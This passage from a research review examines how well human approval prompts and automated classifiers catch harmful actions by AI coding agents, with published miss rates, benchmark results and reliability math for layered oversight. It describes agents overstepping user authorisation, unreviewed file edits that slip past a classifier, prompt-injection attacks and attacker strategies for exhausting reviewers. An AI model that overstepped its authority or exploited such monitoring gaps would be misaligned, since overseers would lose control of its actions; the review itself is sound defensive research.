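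### Trust in a system that is usually right

Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. The best-known evidence comes from driving and radiology.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation did not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking straight at it. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits, but neither prevented these crashes. These drivers saw the obstacle but did not realise in time that they had to act. A reviewer who reads a dangerous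 command and still approves it fails in a similar way.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists with what they presented as an AI system. It suggested a category on the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. (A wrong category is not always a missed cancer, because some of the suggestions were too high.)

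These experiments are good evidence that people go along with a system that has been right so far, even when they are attentive or highly trained. Neither compared systems of different reliability, so they don't show how much faster complacency would grow with a more reliable one.

In a study of AI agents, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who miss a defect usually don't suspect it. In 79% of the tasks where participants left a hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure may briefly restore some vigilance. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. These numbers are small and come from a handful of people. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

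### Inexperience

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners fixed 17%. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but more experienced radiologists also did better than less experienced ones. The programmers' experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Li and colleagues claim that technical experts miss more attacks than other people. With the one-time warning, 6.8% of the experts in their study noticed the attacks, compared with 9.6% of the other participants. But the study had only about 70 experts and 110 others, so the gap could easily be chance. The evidence therefore favours the view that people who know the subject miss less. Even so, the most experienced groups missed 43% of the hidden defects and misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

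### Volume and rarity

The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is the main experimental evidence that large numbers of prompts tire people. It is consistent with users' reports of approval fatigue and with the number who switch prompts off.

Yan's results suggest that showing people fewer prompts may not solve the problem, because they don't automatically give the remaining ones more attention. One group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Including the overreaching actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% went through. However, Yan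 assigned some of the late recruits to the rule-writing group without randomising, and nobody in the study saw enough prompts to become truly tired.

The baggage-screening and radiology experiments are strong evidence that rarity makes people miss more, but none of the experiments with agents varied how rare the bad actions were. Among the tests in which people approved or refused commands, Anthropic's had the rarest bad actions and the highest miss rate, as the prevalence effect would predict. But its participants, commands and setting also differed from those of the other tests, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rarity.

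### Does agent design make oversight worse?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that these misses result largely from how companies build agents. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging the safety of each step, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Tired users start approving steps without thinking. Over months, they also get less practice at the work itself and become less able to recognise mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

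Mitchell and colleagues add a risk specific to AI, which is that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careless approval even more likely.

The support for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's test is consistent with fatigue, but the decline happened within single sessions, far too quickly to be a loss of skill. The evidence on skill comes mainly from other uses of automation and AI, such as essay writing, and Mitchell and colleagues call part of it initial. They present the training loop only as a possibility.

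One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed, so people can improve quickly when they learn about their mistakes. But users of agents rarely get such feedback, and frequent users in the experiment did no better than others.

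Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem. They want agents to group related actions so that a user can review them together, and to ask users for their own judgement before showing a recommendation. They also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work without AI, and plant errors to find out when someone needs a rest or retraining. They think tools alone are not enough because explanations can themselves create misplaced trust, as the green ticks did in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

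The argument for better-designed review is that people's performance varies a lot with the interface. Hossain and colleagues more than halved the miss rate without training anyone. Li and colleagues found that 25% of people noticed an attack when an alert interrupted them, compared with 8.6% after a one-time warning, though they report two different sets of group sizes, so the exact gap is uncertain. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they will engage with a decision they understand and care about.

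Anthropic has instead taken most of the decisions away from users, but it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice makes sense if people check a few important actions more carefully than hundreds of routine ones. None of these experiments has directly tested whether they do.

The improved interfaces were also tested under favourable conditions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, every second action was malicious and each session had only 12 decisions. They expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend experiments that vary how often violations occur. If their best interface reduced misses by the same proportion in Anthropic's test, the miss rate among people who had already answered 50 prompts would fall from about 95% to 42%.

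## How often do automated checks miss bad actions?

In the test where people approved 86% of planted dangerous commands, Anthropic's permission classifier let through 11% of the same commands. On other sets of bad actions, the published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%. The rates differ mostly because testers chose different actions and counted misses differently. These miss rates matter more now that interactive Claude Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

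### What the classifier sees

The classifier does not review reads, searches and edits inside the project folder, or actions that the user's permission rules allow. However, auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any Python program. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and work that the agent hands to another agent.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier. Withholding tool results keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the classifier, but it also removes some facts the classifier needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked that job up or guessed. *Intent Contracts* (2026) points out that this design also hides the agent's reason for choosing an action. When Anthropic tried including the explanations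 and tool results, the classifier did worse on real dangerous actions. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest bad actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier checks each action against more than twenty rules. These cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or credentials, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. An action that matches a rule can still go ahead if it fits a listed exception or the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

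The classifier reasons step by step only about actions that its quick first pass has flagged, so this reasoning can lift a block but cannot block an action that the first pass missed.

### Published miss rates

Anthropic published most of the available rates itself. The highest come from an outside stress test called AmPermBench. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and checked every change that the agent tried to make. (Ji also led the study of vague instructions in which agents often touched the wrong object.)

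| Bad actions in the test | Sample | Published | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions at Anthropic | 52 | March 2026 | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | March 2026 | 5.7% |
| AmPermBench, all unauthorised actions | 142 | April 2026 | 81.0% |
| AmPermBench, only those the classifier reviewed | 91 | April 2026 | 70.3% |
| Commands shown to human testers | 1,053 | August 2026 | 11% |
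| Apollo Research's attacks | Not published | August 2026 | 12%, then 7% after changes |

The interval around the 17% is wide, but sampling error can't explain the gap between 17% and 81%. The 95% interval for AmPermBench's 81% runs from 73.8% to 87.4%.

### Recognising danger and recognising consent

Data leaks are probably the easiest of these actions to judge, because sending passwords to an unknown address looks wrong almost regardless of what the user asked for. Many of the 1,000 synthetic attempts were disguised, though. The commands in the tester study were also clearly dangerous. Unlike the human testers, the classifier did no worse on them late in a session, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands there were, so the sample of 1,053 may be less informative than its size suggests.

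To catch overeager actions, the classifier has to determine what the user agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

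AmPermBench consists entirely of cases like this. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The agent may cancel job-dev-4812-a but must not cancel job-dev-4812-s. The other tasks involve deleting branches or stored files and restarting services. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something the user hadn't authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through.

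Among the changes that the classifier reviewed, it blocked 27 of 91 unauthorised ones (30%) and 22 of 69 authorised ones (32%). Its d′ on these tasks was therefore about zero, which is no better than blocking at random. The 32% is probably somewhat inflated, because the agent often retried a blocked command on one target at a time and each retry counted separately.

Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests cover different work. To estimate its own miss rate, a company would need to know how often its agents face such ambiguity. If 10% of their bad actions resembled those in AmPermBench and the rest resembled the 52 in Anthropic's test, the expected miss rate would be about 23%. If half did, the rate would be 49%.

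The measured miss rate can depend on where a tester puts the instruction that makes an agent propose a risky action. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, tried two places. Auto mode blocked some of the actions when the instruction was in the system prompt, but allowed all of them when the same instruction was in the user's message. Allowing them was arguably correct, since the user had asked for them, but a tester who counted them as bad would report a miss rate of 100%.

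### Edits that nobody reviews

In AmPermBench, 93 of the 253 changes were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier never reviews. Of those 93 edits, 51 were unauthorised, and all 51 took effect. Nearly all of the 51 happened when the agent was deleting stored files. If it couldn't find the expected command-line tool, it opened the file that listed the stored objects and removed entries by hand. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent used the most natural tool available and wasn't trying to evade the check.

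The size of this gap depends on how the researchers built the test. They simulated the systems and stored each system's state in project files, so editing a file had the same effect as running a command. In an ordinary programming project, a bad edit usually does nothing until somebody runs the code. But some teams also manage servers and data pipelines through project files, and version control is little help if an automated process applies a change before anyone reviews it.

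AmPermBench's 81% rate is the relevant one for the executed bad actions formula, because an unreviewed bad action does as much damage as one the classifier wrongly allows. The 70.3% rate is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how much a better classifier could help.

### Who decides which actions were bad?

Anthropic took its 52 real actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore contains only bad actions that somebody noticed. If the actions that people overlook are harder for the classifier to catch, its miss rate on all real bad actions is above 17%.

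In AmPermBench, an AI model applies a fixed rule to each action to determine whether the user authorised its target. Some requests are worded "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs". The rule still counts only the user's own jobs as authorised, though some people would read the request more broadly. Anthropic's instructions to the classifier favour the narrow reading, so it is fair to hold auto mode to it, but a more lenient rule would have produced a lower miss rate.

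A person checked 50 of the AI model's labels and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. But if the same share of all 253 labels were disputed, about 30 would need to be reconsidered. Most of the disputes they describe were about file edits with no clear target, or about whether it matters that the agent edited a file instead of using the proper command.

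Other researchers have had similar trouble with labels. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a Claude model labelled 128 scenarios twice. The two passes agreed in every scenario on what the user had authorised, but they agreed on the harmful-action labels in only 104. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a person agreed with 97% of an AI judge's decisions about whether an agent had exceeded its authority. The judge could treat information as within scope where the person read the authorisation more narrowly. A judge that tends to do this would overlook some bad actions, so nobody would count them as misses.

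### Attacks that the developer never saw

The classifier has also changed since March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By August, Anthropic had given it more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic had also added leaks of code or secrets to the actions the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. These changes may have helped, but the fall from 17% in March to 11% in August isn't evidence that they did, because the two tests used different actions.

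Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, made a better comparison. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

Without a held-out set, a developer could fix each known attack and report a miss rate of zero, even if slightly different attacks still worked. On Apollo's held-out attacks, the stronger classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. So the changes helped with attacks Anthropic had not seen. If the old miss rate on the held-out attacks was 12%, the new one would be about 8%. The published fall from 12% to 7% covers both the held-out attacks and those Anthropic had been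 able to study.

The held-out set is a weaker test of unfamiliar kinds of attack, because Apollo supplied both sets and may have used similar ideas in each. It also loses its value as a test once the developer starts fixing the weaknesses it exposes. Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks Apollo used, or whether the stronger classifier also blocked more harmless actions.

Anthropic used the 52 real actions to tune the quick first pass, so the published miss rate on them may be too low.

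### How many false blocks is a miss worth?

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions by its employees, and it reports results with and without the reasoning step:

| | Quick pass only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If a company's agents submitted 100,000 actions to the classifier, 100 of them bad, the quick pass alone would miss about 7 bad actions and wrongly block about 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the reasoning step would raise the misses to 17 and cut the false blocks to about 400. It therefore avoids about 800 false blocks for each additional miss, which is a good trade if a typical miss takes an hour to repair but a terrible one if it destroys a production database.

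The reasoning step makes the classifier more lenient and also better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, raising d′ from about 2.9 to 3.6. Both values overstate how well it separates them, because most harmless actions in real traffic look nothing like the dangerous ones. On AmPermBench, which deliberately compares actions that look alike, d′ was about zero.

False blocks do less damage in auto mode than if each one stopped the session, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. They still make it hard to interpret how often the classifier intervenes. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if each session contained 26 harmless actions and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of such actions, about 10% of sessions would include a block even with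 no dangerous actions.

### Harm in real sessions

Test sets can't settle whether auto mode leads to less harm than manual approval. Anthropic's comparison of flagged user sessions at least concerns real use. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant a rating of 7 or more out of 10, where 7 is something like deleting rows from a production database. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

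These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't explain what causes a flag. Suppose each mode had ten seriously harmful sessions and the safety systems flagged all of them. If the systems flagged a total of 159 sessions in manual mode and 417 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of seriously harmful sessions was the same. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if the systems also flag sessions for dangerous attempts that the classifier blocked.

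Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the two groups of users may have differed. People with manual approval may also have let some commands run without an approval prompt. The comparison is still a useful check on the laboratory results, and it found a difference in the same direction. To measure the effect of auto mode itself, Anthropic would have to assign users to a mode at random and count the harm in all their sessions.

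### Other automated checks

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, which limits where the agent can write and whether it can use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether the first may cross those limits. According to OpenAI's documentation, this reviewer doesn't check routine actions that the sandbox allows. If the agent deletes the wrong file in a folder where it may write, the reviewer won't check the deletion.

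Claw Times reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7% of prompt injections. It also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests it received, and that 99.93% of all actions went ahead, including those that needed no review. The last two figures imply that Auto-review reviewed about 8% of actions.

In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, attacks on Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access, so the sandbox and the reviewer together let through about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Some of those attacks may never have reached the reviewer, so the 31% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.7%. But a buyer who relied on the 0.7% would greatly overestimate the protection in that test.

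Fixed restrictions don't depend on a model's judgement, but they can interfere with legitimate work. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) switched security settings on and off in six coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Cutting off the network reduced the attack success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it lowered the agents' scores on their legitimate tasks by 24.5 percentage points. Banning specific dangerous commands reduced attacks without that loss, although agents could sometimes reach the same result through a command that was still allowed.

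Even an automated check that interpreted the text of every command perfectly would miss some harmful actions. For example, the command "make clean" runs whatever the project's Makefile specifies, which could delete temporary files or all the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compared several automated approvers on such cases and proposed their own, Caper. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changed, and gives that record to an AI model, which keeps the changes or restores the earlier state.

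The study used 682 tasks from an existing benchmark, SABER, and 102 new ones in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each new task had a matching version with the same command but a harmless tool.

| Approver | Harm on SABER | Harm on hidden-tool tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Fixed rules with an AI judge (CARE) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
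| General safety model (gpt-oss-safeguard) | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

These figures are shares of tasks that ended in harm, not miss rates, because the agent sometimes avoided the harm without help. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier and another company's model as the agent, so the results are better evidence about Anthropic's design than about the product people use. Caper used the same two models inside Claude Code, so the last two rows are a fair comparison.

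Stricter judgement wouldn't have solved the problem, because it also stops harmless actions. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper's AI model the full conversation but no record of what the command did, harm fell to 17.6%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the record, Caper blocked only 1.0% of them in the same set-up. The large gain on hidden tools is partly due to the test, because Wu and colleagues designed those tasks around the kind of harm Caper can observe. On SABER, which other researchers wrote, the improvement inside Claude Code was about five percentage points.

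Caper also has to keep commands offline while it tests them, because it can't undo a message that has already left the machine. A malicious tool might detect the test and behave well until it is over. Neither benchmark includes attackers who adapt to the check, and such attackers generally get more past a check than a fixed test set would suggest. Johann Rehberger reported success rates of up to 80% against auto mode, but Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that these come from only five runs per attack, too few for a precise rate.

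## Do several layers of oversight multiply their protection?

On the same 1,053 dangerous commands, Anthropic's classifier missed 11% and people missed 86%. If a command had to get past both, the share getting through would be the product of the two rates, 9.5%, only if the layers failed independently. That would mean people were just as likely to miss a command the classifier missed as one it caught.

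The combined miss rate of several layers depends on how much their misses overlap, as well as on each layer's own miss rate. Two layers that each miss 10% of bad actions will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, 10% if they miss the same actions, and none if their misses never overlap.

### Both layers on the same commands

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Anthropic did not publish the full table, so the other cells and the percentages below are calculated from these two counts and the totals for each layer.

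| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier and the human reviewers both missed 110 commands, or 10.4%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 100, or 9.5%. People approved 95% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, against 86% overall, so adding a person after the classifier would have reduced the misses only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The reduction is small mostly because people missed so many commands. Even if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught only 16 of the 116, and because the misses overlapped more than that, they caught six.

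If the 1,053 results were unrelated, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But they may well be related, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and the same ones may have been shown repeatedly. Suppose there were 20, each shown equally often, and the classifier always judged a given command the same way. Its 116 misses would then come from about two commands, and the 95% figure would mostly reflect how people reacted to those two.

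Each person also decided without a classifier screening the commands first, and the table only matches up the person's decisions with the classifier's. People who know that software has already screened a command might look at it less carefully, which would bring the real joint miss rate even closer to 11%.

The table also shows that protection depends heavily on who has the final say. Even where multiplication is valid, it assumes that either layer can stop an action alone. If people had instead reviewed only the commands the classifier blocked, with the power to overrule it, and had decided as they did in the test, they would have released 800 of them. Including the 116 that the classifier allowed, 916 commands (87%) would have run, which is slightly worse than having no classifier. People would presumably be more careful with a command that came with a warning, but they would have to be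 far more careful for this arrangement to beat the classifier alone.

### Why hard cases break the multiplication

Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical software very reliable by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side. If each version failed once in 1,000 inputs and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in a million inputs.

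John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions that decided by majority were still about ten times as reliable as single versions on average, although some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

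Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why this should happen even if the teams never communicate. Their argument carries over to oversight. Let a(x) be the chance that the classifier misses a particular bad action x, and b(x) the chance that a person does. If the two decide separately, the chance that both miss x is a(x) × b(x). The joint miss rate is the average of that product over all bad actions:

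P(both miss) = average of a(x)b(x) = (average of a × average of b) + covariance of a and b

The last step follows from the definition of covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The covariance is positive when actions that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams come from one population of programmers, so a(x) and b(x) are the same function. The covariance is then a variance, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. They illustrated this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but they land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because a tail on one coin makes the second condition more likely.

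The effect is much larger when failures are rare and concentrated in a few hard cases. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and each of the rest causes between 10% and 70% of possible programs to fail. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.003% of inputs, but in this example both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many.

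The gap between 9.5% and 10.4% in Anthropic's test was small because people missed so much. The joint rate could not have exceeded the classifier's own 11.0%, which left little room for a gap. The small gap therefore doesn't show that dependence hardly matters. Dependence distorts the calculation most when both layers are good.

A factor that affects only one layer adds nothing to the covariance. People refused fewer commands late in a session, but the classifier's block rate stayed flat, so fatigue can't explain the overlap in the table. More likely, some commands looked more ordinary than others to both people and the classifier.

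If 5% of bad actions look harmless to every layer, adding layers cannot bring the joint miss rate below 5%. One of Eckhardt and Lee's examples uses a distribution of difficulty that they chose for illustration. If programs failed independently, five of them voting by majority would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. If some inputs were harder for all the programs, it would take 17 programs to reach that failure rate.

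Hardware engineers often correct for shared failures with a beta factor, the probability that when one component fails, the others fail too from a common cause. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites a range of 0.07 to 0.4 for which some data exist. If two emergency pumps each fail to start 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 demands on average. With a beta factor in that range, both will fail at least 7 to 40 times in 10,000. Littlewood doubts that one fixed factor is enough. If engineers mostly remove faults peculiar to one component, shared faults will make up a growing share of those that remain. The same could happen to a classifier whose developer fixes the blatant misses first.

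### Which second layer helps most

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. The functions a(x) and b(x) can then differ, which reduces the chance of simultaneous failure. If one method is strong exactly where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

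In an invented example, half of all bad actions are data leaks and half are cases where the agent exceeds what the user asked for. A classifier misses 2% of the leaks and 20% of the overreach, or 11% on average. The company can add one of three layers, each of which decides separately on any given action:

| Added layer | Leaks missed | Overreach missed | Average | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
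| Same strengths | 2% | 20% | 11% | 2.0% |
| Opposite strengths | 20% | 2% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Different but weak | 90% | 15% | 52.5% | 2.4% |

Multiplying the average miss rates would predict a joint miss rate of 1.2% for both of the first two. The layer with opposite strengths leaves a fifth as many misses as the one with the same strengths, although their average miss rates are identical. The weak layer does worst even though it spots overreach better than the classifier does, so a difference in strengths does not make up for a poor enough layer. Adding an exact copy of the classifier that always gave the same answers would leave the joint miss rate at 11%.

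Negative covariance should be measured before anyone relies on it. Littlewood and Miller found it in data from one experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived and see no way to justify assuming it in a real application.

The most promising way to make layers of agent oversight differ is probably to give each layer different information. A second person reading an opaque command such as "make clean" would not help much, but a record of the files the command changed, like the one Caper produces, gives the second layer information the first lacked.

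Anthropic makes a similar argument that two of its defences against prompt injection compound. One scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspicious text. The other is the permission classifier, which doesn't receive the text the agent reads. An attack has to evade the scan and then produce an action that looks like something the user wanted. The different inputs are a good reason to expect the two defences to miss fewer of the same attacks. But Anthropic has not published how many attacks got past each defence and how many got past both, so outsiders can't check how far the protection multiplies. An attacker could also search for attacks that defeat both.

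Testing can reduce the differences between layers. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If a company trains its reviewers and tunes its classifier on the same collection of past incidents, both may improve on those incidents but remain weak on the same unfamiliar ones.

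### How one layer changes the other

The calculations so far have used fixed miss rates, but a person's miss rate depends on what the software sends them. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are bad, and a classifier misses 11% of the bad ones and flags 0.4% of the harmless ones. If a person reviews everything the classifier allows, they see 11 bad actions among about 996,000, or one in 90,000, compared with one in 10,000 without the classifier. A better classifier makes bad actions rarer among those the person reviews, and people miss more of what is rare. If the person reviews only what the classifier flags, they see 89 bad actions among about 4,100, or one in 46. It is far easier to stay alert at that rate, but the person never sees the 11 bad actions that the classifier missed.

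Reducing the number of prompts can therefore make bad actions rarer or more common among the remaining prompts, depending on which ones the software removes. It should also reduce fatigue. In Anthropic's test, people refused 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. If the same reviewer would refuse 17% of the bad actions in a short list and 5% of those in a long one, the reviewer would stop more bad actions with the short list, provided it contains at least 30% of the bad actions in the long one.

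Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 agent actions, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking. An AI model scored each action's risk, and the software sent every action above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. This reviewer was a formula that caught every dangerous action in its first 25 reviews. Its catch rate then fell by two percentage points with each further review until it reached 20%.

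When the software escalated every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. At the best threshold, it escalated 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. With a capacity of 10 or 50 reviews instead of 25, escalating everything was also worse than escalating only some actions, by 13 and 17 percentage points respectively.

No people took part, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data. He acknowledges that the result follows from this assumption. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike the people in Anthropic's test, and two thirds of the actions it sees are dangerous. The simulation shows that more review can reduce safety if reviewers' attention declines fast enough, but the best share of actions to escalate in practice could be quite different from 64%. People may also not become more careful when they see fewer prompts, as in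 Yan's experiment with rules written in advance.

An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the software escalated 88% of harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with a stream of 50. When it escalated 26%, the attack kept failing until the stream reached about 100 actions. At 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time with either version of the software. The early failures imply that the software always escalated the malicious action. A higher threshold for escalation makes that less certain, so the simulation leaves out part of the risk of escalating less.

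Software can also affect a reviewer's judgement directly. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer support. They warn that such support can make decisions worse and that common ways of assessing it may miss the harm. A company that wants to know how often two layers both miss a bad action therefore has to plant bad actions and test the layers together, because even an accurate test of the reviewer alone measures them in conditions that the other layer will change.

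### An estimate for a million actions

Suppose again that agents take a million actions and that one in 10,000 is bad. The base rate is an assumption, and it gives 100 bad actions. For the classifier, the published miss rates run from 5.7% on synthetic data leaks to 81% on deliberately ambiguous requests. For people, take the 24% that Hossain and colleagues measured with their best interface and the 95% from late in Anthropic's sessions. The expected numbers of executed bad actions are then:

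| Oversight | Low miss rates | High miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 24 | 95 |
| Classifier alone | 6 | 81 |
| Both, if independent | 1.4 | 77 |
| Both, with complete overlap | 6 | 81 |

With the low miss rates, dependence between the layers could let through four times as many failures as multiplication predicts, but with the high rates it barely matters because the person stops so few failures either way.

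If the layers fail independently, the answer ranges from 1.4 to 77, a factor of about 55, because the classifier's miss rate varies by a factor of 14 and the person's by a factor of 4. A company could narrow the classifier's range by finding out which kinds of bad action its own agents propose.

The base rate is a bigger problem, because the result is proportional to it and none of the published tests measures it in ordinary use. If it could plausibly lie anywhere between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, it alone makes the result uncertain by a factor of 100, which is more than both miss rates contribute together. The full range is then 0.14 to 770 executed bad actions per million.

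False blocks are easier to estimate. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from 10,000 real actions, so allowing only for sampling error, the number of false blocks would be between about 2,900 and 5,400, with 4,000 as the best guess. If the classifier misses 11% of bad actions, 4,000 false blocks would be roughly 45 for each bad action stopped. The false-block rate would be much higher for work full of near-identical targets. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a rate of 19.8% for the stress test with ambiguous requests, which would mean almost 200,000 false blocks, but few companies' ordinary work can resemble that test so closely.

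The same figures help decide whether a person should review everything the classifier allows. With an 11% miss rate, the classifier allows about 996,000 actions, 11 of them bad. If people caught 5% of the bad actions, as in the two-by-two table, they would stop about 0.6 of them. Reviewing all the allowed actions would take about 4,400 hours at 16 seconds per decision, the median for the simplest prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. If people also refused 3% of the harmless actions, as Claude Code users do, they would interrupt the agents another 30,000 times.

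Suppose the company could instead pick out 10,000 high-stakes actions that include half of the remaining bad ones. Reviewing them with the best interface from that experiment, at 33 seconds per decision, would take about 92 hours and stop four of the 11. This estimate assumes a 24% miss rate, which comes from a test in which half of the actions were malicious. Only about one in 1,800 of the actions reviewed here would be malicious, so four is probably too high.

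A different base rate would change the number of bad actions stopped under both plans by the same proportion. A company can therefore tell which plan stops more bad actions per hour of review without knowing its base rate, but it needs the base rate to judge whether either plan is worth the hours.

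## Why is it hard to red-team a company's live deployment?

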